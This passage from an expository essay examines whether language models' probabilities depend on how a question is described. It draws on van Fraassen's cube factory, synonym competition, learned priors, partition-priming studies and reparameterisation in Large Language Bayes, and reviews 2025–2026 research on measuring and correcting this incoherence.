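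Even this distribution depends on a setting called the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary choice, since developers typically use it in training.

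The distribution over strings obeys the probability axioms, but its events are pieces of text. "The edge is below 1 cm" and "the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre" are different strings, and they can have different probabilities because one may be a more common thing to write. The axioms also don't connect the replies to two different prompts, so a model could give "Yes" a probability of 0.5 after the edge question and 0.125 after the volume question without violating them. These numbers conflict only if we treat both as probabilities of one proposition, the claim about the cube that both questions express. We have to construct a distribution over propositions from the distribution over strings, and there is more than one way to do it.

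Keeling and Street consider several rules, which they call bridge principles, for deriving a model's credence in a claim from its token probabilities. The simple rule equates the credence with the probability of the token "Yes" after a prompt that asks whether the claim is true. But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the claim, so counting only "Yes" is arbitrary. The additive rule therefore adds the probabilities of "Yes" and all its equivalents.

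Suppose we ask a model whether a cube's edge is below 1 cm and find these probabilities for the start of its reply:

| Start of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.20 |
| "No" or an equivalent | 0.20 |
| "Probably" or "Perhaps" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

The simple rule gives a credence of 0.40 and the additive rule gives 0.60. The additive rule also gives a credence of 0.20 that the edge is not below 1 cm, found by adding up the ways of saying no. The two additive credences sum to 0.80 instead of 1, so the additive rule makes the model look incoherent whenever the model gives some probability to a reply that neither affirms nor denies the claim.

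Keeling and Street also try a normalised rule, which divides the total for "Yes" by the combined total for "Yes" and "No", giving 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. They reject it because it discards words such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably", because the word and its probability express degrees of confidence on separate scales. This difficulty is greatest for default confidence, because we would expect a model to begin its reply with "unsure" or "it depends" when a question, like the cube factory, comes with almost no evidence.

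Their last objection applies to all these rules. A model can give different token probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and starting from one prompt rather than the other is arbitrary. We can't solve this by declaring one prompt correct, just as a defender of indifference can't declare edge length the correct parameter. A rule could average over all equivalent prompts, but it would need weights for them, as meta-indifference needed weights for the ways of drawing a chord.

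Stated confidence avoids some of these problems because the model writes the number itself, but the number can vary between replies. If a model writes 0.5 in 60 per cent of its replies to the edge question and 0.125 in the rest, we could take its credence to be the most common figure, 0.5, or the average, 0.35. A researcher who asked each question only once could also mistake this chance variation for an effect of the wording.

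The choice of reading matters in practice. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, statistics on mental health conditions among hospital staff. When a multiple-choice question asked for the probability that a particular worker had anxiety, the model put 99.96 per cent of its probability on the correct option, 11 per cent. In a free reply based on the same statistics, it first named anxiety as the most prevalent condition, but then calculated 14.56 per cent for burnout and 10.54 per cent for anxiety. A difference like this comes from comparing two kinds of output, and does not show whether the model treats edges and volumes alike.

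### Probability split among synonyms

Researchers found the problem behind the additive rule well before Keeling and Street wrote about credences. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied multiple-choice questions, where the usual method was to pick the option with the highest string probability. They noticed that different ways of writing the same answer compete for a limited amount of probability. If the correct option is "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count towards it, so a wrong option with no common synonyms can score higher.

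Under the simple rule, an answer's probability depends on how many other ways the language has to express it. This resembles Keynes's example of a book of unknown colour, where splitting red into crimson and scarlet changed the probability of red. The additive rule adds up the synonyms' probabilities, so splitting an answer into more synonyms doesn't change the total, but someone first has to decide which words count as synonyms.

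Holtzman and colleagues scored each option without listing its synonyms. They divided the option's probability after the question by its probability given only the general setting of the task, so that an option wasn't penalised for being rare in every context. This improved results for all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested, on a variety of question sets. But the score can be greater than 1, so it helps to rank the options without giving any of them a probability.

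*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when the split can affect the ranking. For each option, it compares the probability of the exact wording with the total for all its synonyms, and adds up the differences. We usually can't list all the synonyms, but the split can't change which option wins if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose the options "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.40. If the probabilities were instead 0.25 and 0.30, the remaining 0.45 could reverse the order.

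This limit is useful for marking tests but less useful here, because the cube factory question is about the size of a probability. In the example where "whirlpool bath" is sure to win, its total could still be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70.

Splitting probability between phrases that mean the same thing can also make a model look incoherent when it isn't. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses a patient, where "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both mean that the case is urgent. After one prompt the phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and after a reworded prompt with the same information they have 0.20 and 0.40. Someone who tracked only "urgent review" would see its probability fall, but the total probability of an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

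Dixon proposes that researchers declare in advance which phrases stand for which states of the world, add up the probabilities of the phrases for each state, and then correct these totals using cases with known probabilities. For example, the correction might turn a total of 0.60 for urgent phrases into a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent. In experiments with two models, this method did better than the probabilities the models wrote out. Its results were largely stable when Dixon paraphrased the prompts, but they still depended on the order of the evidence. We couldn't use the correction on the cube factory because it needs reference cases where the right probability is known, and the dispute is over whether that probability is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8.

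*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "PARIS", and controls for this by keeping the format of its prompts and answers consistent. Asking for a single letter, such as A or B, further reduces the number of ways to express the same answer, but any general bias toward one letter then affects the result.

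### A default learned from data

Unlike the person in van Fraassen's puzzle, who knows nothing about the factory, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text. Its default confidence reflects that text and any later training, so we can't assume that an answer of 1/2 comes from indifference over edge length. The training text may include accounts of machines that cut metal to a set length. It may also include discussions of the cube factory itself, so the model could be repeating a published answer.

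The effect of training is easy to see in simpler tasks. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked a small version of Llama 3 to count the letters in rows of identical letters. The lengths were evenly spread from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered on common numbers, such as multiples of ten. The model did well when the true length was one of these numbers, but for most other lengths it was wrong every time. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt improved performance substantially on some of the study's tasks.

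In that experiment, the prompt contained the right answer and the learned preference interfered with it. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) tested three small models with no evidence about the answer. The models saw random strings of letters and were asked which shift cipher had produced them. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and there are 26 possible shifts. Random strings carry no information about the shift, and the shifts form a finite list with no obvious rival partition, so indifference would give each a probability of 1/26, or about 4 per cent. None of the models came close to this, and each had its own uneven distribution. One of the two Gemma models concentrated its probability heavily around a single shift.

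Cheng and colleagues suggest that this peak may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three. If so, the preference isn't arbitrary in Bertrand's sense, because a person who knew that most such puzzles use a shift of three would also lean towards it when the message gave no clue. But the peak could equally come from a tendency to write the digit 3, like the one Gu and colleagues found when they asked a model for a random digit. The three models also differ, which shows that learning from text doesn't lead to one shared default.

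Learning from text makes it more plausible that a model's response to wording is reasonable. Van Fraassen's puzzle doesn't give figures like the 70 and 90 per cent in the factory example, and someone with no evidence could only guess at them. A model trained on many descriptions of real factories might have learned rough versions of those figures, and could then be right to answer differently when a question mentions volume.

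But the frequencies in text show how often people write something, which can differ from how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues' rows of letters were no more likely to have 50 letters than 47, even though people write "50" far more often. Similarly, a model might favour 1/2 for the cube because people usually describe cubes by their edges, regardless of what the factories actually produce. A model's default can therefore depend on the training data and still be a poor guide to the cubes, though better use of that data might settle the right starting probability.

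## What models do when outcomes are divided or parameterised differently

Researchers can test whether a probability depends on the description by describing the same event in different ways. Psychologists have done this with people for more than twenty years, and their results suggest what to look for in a language model.

### The hottest day of the week

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests a partition with two members (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), so indifference gives 1/2. The second suggests a partition into seven days, so indifference gives 1/7. In four studies, people's answers leaned towards the probability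 that the wording suggested.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of this work with 603 Americans. The median probability for Sunday was 23.75 per cent with the two-outcome wording and 15 per cent with the seven-day wording. The effects were mostly weaker than in 2003, and two of the original results did not replicate. One concerned the probability that a particular company's shares would rise more than any other stock in an index of 30. The company was General Motors in 2003 and IBM in the replication, because General Motors had since left the index. The other was a choice between $10 for certain and a $50 bet on the same kind of event. In 2003, 23 per cent of people took the bet under the two-outcome wording and 11 per cent under the other wording, compared with 21 and 24 per cent in the replication.

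Some of this could be a reasonable response to wording, since a person who asks whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day may seem to have a reason for singling out Sunday. Another of Ding and Feldman's questions counts against that explanation. They asked for the probability that the week's warmest day would be a weekday, which is 5/7, or 71 per cent, by counting days. The median answer was 71 per cent when the wording suggested seven days and 60 per cent when it suggested two outcomes. If people had taken the two-outcome wording as a hint that the event was likely, their answers should have been higher with that wording, but they were lower and closer to 1/2.

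The hottest-day question is easier than the cube factory because hardly anyone would defend the answer 1/2. Nothing distinguishes Sunday from the other six days, and giving each day 23.75 per cent would make the total 166 per cent. People's answers can still pass a simpler test. Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, and the two answers generally added up to about 100 per cent.

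Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same bias towards equal probabilities when people assigned probabilities to a list of events, including ranges of a continuous quantity. An analyst who splits the lower end of a price range into more intervals will therefore tend to get higher probabilities for low prices. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

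*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains the pattern with a model in which people combine a sample of remembered or imagined cases with a prior that treats the M outcomes they are considering alike. In a simple version, the prior counts as one extra case for each outcome. If Sunday is hottest in k of n imagined weeks, the estimate is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + M)

With Sunday hottest in 2 of 10 imagined weeks, this gives 3/12, or 0.25, for two outcomes and 3/17, or 0.18, for seven. With 20 out of 100, it gives 0.21 and 0.20, so the partition matters less when there are more cases to draw on. Each estimate is coherent within its own partition, but anyone who would give both is incoherent, like someone who applies the principle of indifference separately to edges and volumes.

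### Three labels that don't add up to one

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two AI systems for this kind of incoherence. They were Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a question with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The test used 160 cases, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the systems judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, they read part of a medical abstract and judged whether the answer to its research question was yes, no or inconclusive.

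Li and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions about each of the three labels: whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once which of the three applied. Every prompt defined the labels and stated that exactly one was correct. A coherent system's probabilities for the three labels must therefore sum to 1 and average 1/3, whatever the right answers are. For each of the other two kinds of yes-or-no question, its probabilities of "yes" must average 2/3.

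| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it this label? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not this label? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. Qwen's token probabilities added up to 0.71. These probabilities are clearly incoherent, because the choice of question gave no information about which label was right. Random variation doesn't explain the incoherence. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what the variation between repeated calls would produce.

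Jev's errors partly resemble the human pattern. A yes-or-no question suggests two outcomes, and a pull towards 1/2 would raise an average that should be 1/3 and lower one that should be 2/3. Jev's averages for "this label" and "one of the other two" are both closer to 1/2 than they should be, by almost the same amount. Its answers were also much less coherent when it was unsure, which fits the finding that people are pulled less towards 1/2 when they know more. But its average for "not this label" shows no such pull, so a pull towards 1/2 can't be the whole explanation.

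Qwen's token probabilities, by contrast, have averages that are all too low, as they would be if the model leaned towards "no" whatever the question. In 196 of 480 pairs, it gave "yes" a probability below one half both for a label and for its negation. But when Qwen wrote out its probabilities, its average for a single label was 0.342, so the three labels added up to about 1.03. We therefore shouldn't attribute the token probabilities' total of 0.71 to the model in general.

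Li and colleagues used only one wording for each type of question. "Not this label" and "one of the other two" describe the same event, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, so some of the incoherence may come from particular phrases rather than from how the labels were divided.

### Answers rebuilt from parts

Another way to divide a question is by a fact that we don't know. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a news source is careful. It also gives a claim from that source a probability of 0.8 of being true if the source is careful, and 0.4 if it is careless. The law of total probability then fixes the probability that the claim is true:

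0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

The model is incoherent if it gives any other number when we ask about the claim directly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven recent models. The models had to infer a hidden fact from records in the prompt, such as a source's past reports or an inspection log for a faulty machine. Potash asked for the direct answer and each part in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another.

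Potash measured the gap between the direct and rebuilt answers in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A direct answer of 0.75 in the example above would give a gap of about 0.34. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can appear because a model's answers vary with small changes of phrasing, or because they conflict under every phrasing. Potash put some of the questions in three wordings to separate these causes. Gaps of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 on a question would indicate unstable answers with no persistent conflict, while gaps of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35 would be mostly persistent. Potash averaged each question's gaps over the three wordings, squared the average, and subtracted the amount that noise alone would contribute to that square. The persistent gap is the square root of the mean of these figures across questions.

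| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Wording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

DeepSeek's persistent gap can exceed its mean gap because squaring gives large gaps more weight, and DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions but consistently wrong on a few. GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but GLM's comes mainly from unstable answers, so averaging repeated answers would reduce it, while most of Gemini's would remain. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol.

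The persistent gaps show that the models were incoherent, because they had the same records for every question about a case. The gaps were close to zero in the artificial cases that stated every number, where the models only had to calculate. The largest mean gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from claims with several linked parts and evidence given in words such as "usually". More reasoning didn't help, as the two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

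Every question in Potash's test had a correct answer that followed from the records, so the test didn't measure what a model would do without evidence. The sample was also small, with each mean gap averaged over 90 questions.

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues (2026) split a population into two groups, repeatedly split those groups, and asked models for estimates about the groups at each level. For example, a model could estimate how all adults would answer a survey question, then how men and women would, then how younger and older people of each sex would. The group estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population, should add up to the estimate for everyone. They found widespread violations of this rule in leading models.

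They also found that combining estimates for smaller groups often gave a result closer to human survey data than asking directly about the whole population, a pattern they call the macro fallacy. It appeared when they asked models to answer as members of the described groups, and it persisted when they divided the population in other ways. The models seem to contain information about the groups that their direct estimates for the whole population don't fully reflect.

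The finer partition is the right one for the two coins, but Potash's results don't support this as a general rule. When Gemini's direct and rebuilt answers were far apart, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was closer on average. Dividing a question requires more estimates, each of which can be wrong.

### One place under two names

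The United States census divides each county into tracts and each tract into block groups, so a tract's population equals the sum of its block groups' populations. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for these populations one area at a time. The answers are quantities rather than probabilities, but they raise the same problem of division.

For 30 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, the sum of GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group estimates differed from its own estimate for the whole tract by a median of 12.0 per cent. For Grok 4.7, the median difference was 12.6 per cent. Variation between repeated answers would account for only about 5 or 6 per cent. In the worst tracts, the block-group estimates added up to 42 per cent more than the tract estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol and 78 per cent more for Grok.

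Some tracts contain only one block group, so the two names refer to the same area. A larger study of 300 tracts included 60 of these, and three OpenAI models gave estimates 17 to 29 per cent lower when the question called the area a block group. This apparent incoherence may be reasonable, because the name can be evidence about the area's population. Cook County has 1,332 tracts and 4,002 block groups, so the average tract has about three times as many people as the average block group. Someone who hears "block group" and doesn't know that it fills its whole tract has good reason to give a lower estimate.

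Shah and colleagues' explanation supports this reading. They found that models pull uncertain estimates towards a typical size for that kind of area, which they call a sound response to uncertainty. Estimates from ordinary regressions, which used similar information and handled one area at a time, also failed to add up, by about as much as those from the best models. Most of the models and all of the regressions gave totals that were too low for tracts with two block groups and too high for tracts with five. We would expect this from an estimator without information about how many block groups a tract contains.

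Much of the difference could therefore be a reasonable response to wording. We could test this by telling the model that the tract and the block group are the same area. If its two estimates still differed, the different names would no longer justify the difference. Either way, the separate estimates are a problem for a user who knows how the areas fit together. In the smaller study, switching from tract to block-group income estimates changed one of the ten tracts that each main model ranked as poorest, although the census gave the same ten at both levels.

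### One statistical model in two coordinate systems

These studies change how outcomes are divided, whereas Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, changes the parameter. Xu does this within Large Language Bayes, a method Justin Domke proposed in 2025. A user describes a problem in ordinary words, and a language model writes many candidate statistical models for it as computer programs. The method fits each program to the data and averages their answers, giving more weight to programs that made the data more probable.

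The correct weight for a program is its marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability density it assigns to the observed data, averaged over its prior for the unknown quantities. Reparameterising those quantities doesn't change the marginal likelihood, because the change-of-variables rule adjusts the prior density to match the new parameter.

Xu's main example is a standard data set on coaching programmes in eight schools. The statistical model assumes that the schools' true effects vary around an average μ with a typical spread τ, both unknown. We can write it in two ways. The centred program draws each school's effect θ directly from a bell curve with mean μ and spread τ. The non-centred program draws a standard score z from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, then calculates:

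θ = μ + τz

If μ is 5 and τ is 10, a score of 0.3 gives an effect of 8. Any given set of effects and results has the same probability in one program as in the other. Xu confirmed this by comparing the programs' densities at 200,000 points, after adjusting for the change of variables. The largest difference was less than one part in ten trillion, which is rounding error.

The two programs should therefore get equal weight. But the marginal likelihood is usually too hard to calculate, so Large Language Bayes replaces it with an approximation that is never too high on average. The method chooses a simple distribution to stand in for the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data. The basic version of the approximation then satisfies:

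approximate log marginal likelihood = true log marginal likelihood − mismatch

The mismatch measures how badly the simple distribution fits the posterior, and it depends on the choice of parameters. In the centred program, a small τ forces all eight effects close to μ, while a large τ lets them spread out. Plotted against τ, the possible effects form a funnel, which a bell curve fits poorly. In the non-centred program, the prior spread of the scores is 1 whatever τ is, so a bell curve fits much better when the data provide little information about τ.

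Drawing more random samples from the simple distribution improves the approximation. Xu compared several versions, and also calculated the true value to high precision. The weights are proportional to e raised to the power of the numbers for each program:

| Approximation | Centred | Non-centred | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −31.311 | −31.311 | 1 |
| Separate bell curves, 1 sample | −33.411 | −31.605 | 6.1 |
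| Separate bell curves, 2,000 samples | −32.116 | −31.326 | 2.2 |
| Published procedure, 20 samples | −31.983 | −31.325 | 1.9 |
| Published procedure, 2,000 samples | −31.569 | −31.313 | 1.3 |

The 6.1-fold difference comes from a common default method that treats the unknowns as independent. Domke's published procedure uses a bell curve that allows for correlations between them, and the difference falls to 1.9-fold, which is the fairer figure for Large Language Bayes. With artificial data on 64 groups instead of eight schools, the difference was 31.9-fold with the default method and 8.9-fold with the published procedure.

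Always using the non-centred form would not solve the problem. In some of Xu's other examples, including two that modelled different kinds of data, the centred program got more weight. This can happen when the data are informative about τ, because the data then restrict the effects and the funnel matters less.

Unequal weights can change which model seems best. Xu compared the centred eight-schools program with nine simpler models, all of which had lower true marginal likelihoods. With the cruder method and 2,000 samples, eight of the nine ranked above it. The published procedure would also rank at least the best of the nine above it, since that model's log marginal likelihood is −31.456 and the procedure gives the centred program −31.983 with 20 samples. If another model had the same true marginal likelihood as the centred program, and the method calculated that model's value correctly,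 the centred program's probability in a comparison of the two would be about 0.34 instead of 0.5.

This resembles the cube factory, but the fault lies in the approximation, not the choice of prior. A program that draws a cube's edge uniformly between 0 and 2 cm is a different model from one that draws its volume uniformly between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres. They give different probabilities of an edge under 1 cm, and data could favour one over the other. But a program that draws the volume uniformly and calculates the edge from it expresses the same prior as one that draws the edge directly with density 3x²/8. Both give an edge under 1 cm a probability of 1/8. Xu's two programs likewise express the same prior in different coordinates.

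Large Language Bayes also has a prior over the candidate models, which depends on how often the language model writes each one. Xu sets aside the objection that a language model favours a hypothesis merely because there are many ways to express it, since this concerns whether the prior is good. The unequal weights would remain under any prior, because they come from two different estimates of a number that is the same for both programs. This incoherence arises in the calculation done after the language model has written the programs.

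The language model still matters, because it determines which form the program takes. Xu asked six models to write programs for three problems (the eight schools, radon levels by county and baseball players' batting averages), 20 times each, for a total of 360 programs. Of the 328 that Xu could classify, 71 per cent were centred. GPT-4o mini used the centred form in all 47 of its classified programs, and Claude Opus 5 used it in none of 57. Each model's mix of the two forms was much the same for all three problems. GPT-5.5's programs split almost evenly, 27 to 26, so with that model the weight of a hypothesis could change from one run to the next.

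Xu did not run the 360 programs through the full method, and the prompts were simpler than Domke's. The counts measure how often models write each form, but not how often a finished analysis would reach the wrong conclusion.

### A test with the cube factory

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts van Fraassen's questions to a language model in separate conversations and compares the answers. In the closest work with changed units, *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote arithmetic problems without changing their answers, for example by replacing 2 metres with 200 centimetres. Four of the five systems tested did almost as well after the unit changes as before. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98 per cent correct to 70 per cent, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten.

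These problems had definite answers, so Atta-Duncan's test shows whether a system can convert units but doesn't reveal a prior. Changing metres to centimetres also leaves a uniform prior uniform, so to test whether a prior depends on the description, we would need a change such as from a cube's edge length to its volume.

Such a test could describe a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 3 cm. Changing van Fraassen's 2 cm limit would make it easier to notice a model that was repeating 1/2 or 1/8 from published discussions. In separate conversations, researchers would ask for the probability that the edge is below 1 cm, that a face is below 1 square centimetre, and that the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre. They would then repeat this with limits that correspond to an edge of 2 cm, which are 4 square centimetres and 8 cubic centimetres. Three simple priors give these probabilities:

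| Prior | Edge below 1 cm | Edge below 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on edge | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Uniform on face area | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Uniform on volume | 0.04 | 0.30 |

A model that applied indifference separately to each question would give the numbers in the first row when asked about edges and those in the last row when asked about volumes. A model that drew all its answers from one prior would give the same pair of numbers under all three descriptions, though that pair might not appear in the table.

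Several controls would help researchers interpret a difference. They could ask the model whether an edge below 1 cm and a volume below 1 cubic centimetre are the same condition, to check that it can convert between them. They could also restate the edges in millimetres, which should not change the answers, to catch errors like Mistral's. Asking each question in several phrasings, as in Potash's study, would help separate lasting differences from noise. The prompt could say that a coin toss decided which measurement to mention, so that the model could not reasonably treat that choice as evidence. Repeating the test with less famous pairs of quantities, such as the period and frequency of an unknown signal, would reduce the risk that the model had already read the answers.

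It would also be useful to repeat the hottest-day experiment with seven invented machines in place of the days. Researchers could ask the model in one set of conversations for the probability that machine C will be slower than every other machine, and in another set for the probability that the slowest machine will be C. Both answers should be 1/7, so any consistent difference would show that the model's probability depends on the partition the question suggests.

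An arbitrary but coherent prior would be harder to detect, because the model's answers would agree with one another. Researchers would have to compare different models, or versions of the same model with different training, and check whether anything the models had learned about real factories justified the differences between their priors.

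## Ways to fix one probability for a model

Suppose a model answers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to van Fraassen's three questions about cubes with an edge below 1 cm. Its developer can make the three answers agree in several ways, but finding one that also gives a reason for the number they agree on is harder.

### Letting data decide

The developer could score the model on questions with known outcomes and train it to improve its score. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared distance from the truth that we used to compare forecasts about the factories. Suppose a certain kind of event happens with frequency q, and the model always gives it probability p. The model's average score is:

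q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's answer affects only the first term on the right, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q.

Training can favour one measure over the others. Suppose the training questions concern a large collection of real cubes and ask how likely a cube's edge is to be below various lengths. For each length, the best answer is the share of cubes with shorter edges, and together these shares form a distribution. A question about the corresponding face area or volume has the same best answer because it concerns the same cubes. If 30 per cent of the cubes have edges below 1 cm, the best answer is 0.3 for all three quantities. Counting cubes does not require a choice of scale, but a uniform prior does. The best answers to two wordings differ only when the wording is itself evidence, as it was for the factories that people tended to describe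 by whichever quantity was uniform.

The score has to be proper. Developers often use expected calibration error, which is not proper. It groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. Half the answers were right, so an estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had no calibration error. But its Brier score was 0.25, worse than the 0.17 of an estimator that knew how difficult each question was. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result on real medical questions. After a standard correction, the model Jais had a low calibration error, but mainly because its confidence was close to its overall success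 rate on almost every question.

Priors learned from data can be better than flat ones. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for prior distributions over 178 statistics about pay, company finance and health. Most were averages for groups defined by randomly chosen conditions, so the models were unlikely to have read the answers. The models' priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five real samples. When the researchers combined five samples with the priors of one model, o4-mini, the result was closer to the truth in about 70 per cent of comparisons than when they combined the same samples with a nearly flat prior.

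The models chose the shape of each prior themselves, always a Gaussian, a Beta or a log-normal distribution. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve over the logarithm of a quantity, so choosing it instead of a Gaussian is much like choosing the logarithm as the parameter. With enough data on real salaries or company valuations, we can check whether that choice fits.

The choice of scale can still affect the score. Renda and colleagues used a score that adds up a forecast's squared errors at every threshold along a scale. The true distribution gets the best expected score on any scale, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on the scale. If we measured cubes by volume instead of edge length, the score would give more weight to errors about large cubes.

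The larger limitation is that the frequencies are specific to one population. If half the cubes in training had short edges, a well-trained model would answer 1/2. If its users asked about a population where only one cube in eight had a short edge, that answer would add (1/2 − 1/8)², or about 0.14, to its average score. The developer could not have foreseen this from the training scores. Van Fraassen's puzzle doesn't specify a population. We could compare his factory with all factories that make iron cubes or with all makers of metal parts, and the two groups might have quite different frequencies.

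We would also learn little from measuring a single cube from the factory about which probability was reasonable beforehand, because which answer scores better depends on the cube. If its edge is short, 1/2 scores 0.25 and 1/8 scores 0.77, where lower is better. If its edge is long, 1/2 still scores 0.25, but 1/8 scores 0.02.

### Averaging over wordings

When no suitable data exist, the developer could put each question to the model in several wordings and average the answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes a simple version that averages a model's confidence in an answer over several rephrased templates. For the cubes, the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 is 0.292. If the system uses the same three wordings whatever the user typed, it will always return 0.292, so a trader can't profit by switching from edges to volumes.

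If we add a fourth wording that asks whether the edge is below 10 millimetres, and the model answers 1/2 again, the average rises to 0.344, although we have learned nothing about the factory. We could count the two edge wordings as one, but then we need a rule for which wordings count separately. The average depends on how we weight the wordings, and choosing those weights is the problem that meta-indifference failed to solve.

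Equal weights are easy to justify for some kinds of rewriting. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) considers changes such as renumbering the points of a network or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. These changes form a group, because doing one after another gives another change of the same kind and each can be undone. The user therefore gets the same full list of versions whichever one they start with. The numbering of a network also has no meaning, so we have no reason to favour one version.

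Tahmasebi and Weber prove that asking the original question repeatedly can't replace this procedure, because two models can behave identically on one version of a question but have different averages over all versions. A network of 20 points has about 2 × 10¹⁸ numberings, but a random sample is enough, and its required size grows only with the logarithm of that number. By their formula, about 1,300 random numberings would have a 95 per cent chance of at least halving the typical distance from the full average. They also tested four open models. When a model's answers depended on how the input was written, running it on rewritten inputs improved accuracy substantially more than running it the same number of times on the original prompt.

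But we have to choose the group ourselves. We could make our three cube wordings a group by cycling through them, and do the same with the list of four. The theorems hold for both lists, but the average is 0.292 for the list of three and 0.344 for the list of four. Converting between quantities doesn't give us a finite list either. Cubing the edge length gives the volume, cubing the volume gives the ninth power of the edge length, and further cubing never returns us to the edge length. If we allowed every positive power, we would have infinitely many descriptions and no way to give them all equal weight.

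*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from several paraphrases by taking the plain average, the worst case, or a weighted average that favors paraphrases close to the user's wording. Each weight is 1 ÷ (1 + distance), where the distance measures how differently a model represents the paraphrase and the user's wording. The weighted average limits the damage from poor paraphrases, but with the cubes it would make the probability depend on the description again. Suppose the area wording is at distance 1 from both the edge and volume wordings, which are at distance 2 from each other. The weighted average is then 0.36 for someone who asks about edges and 0.23 for someone who asks about volumes.

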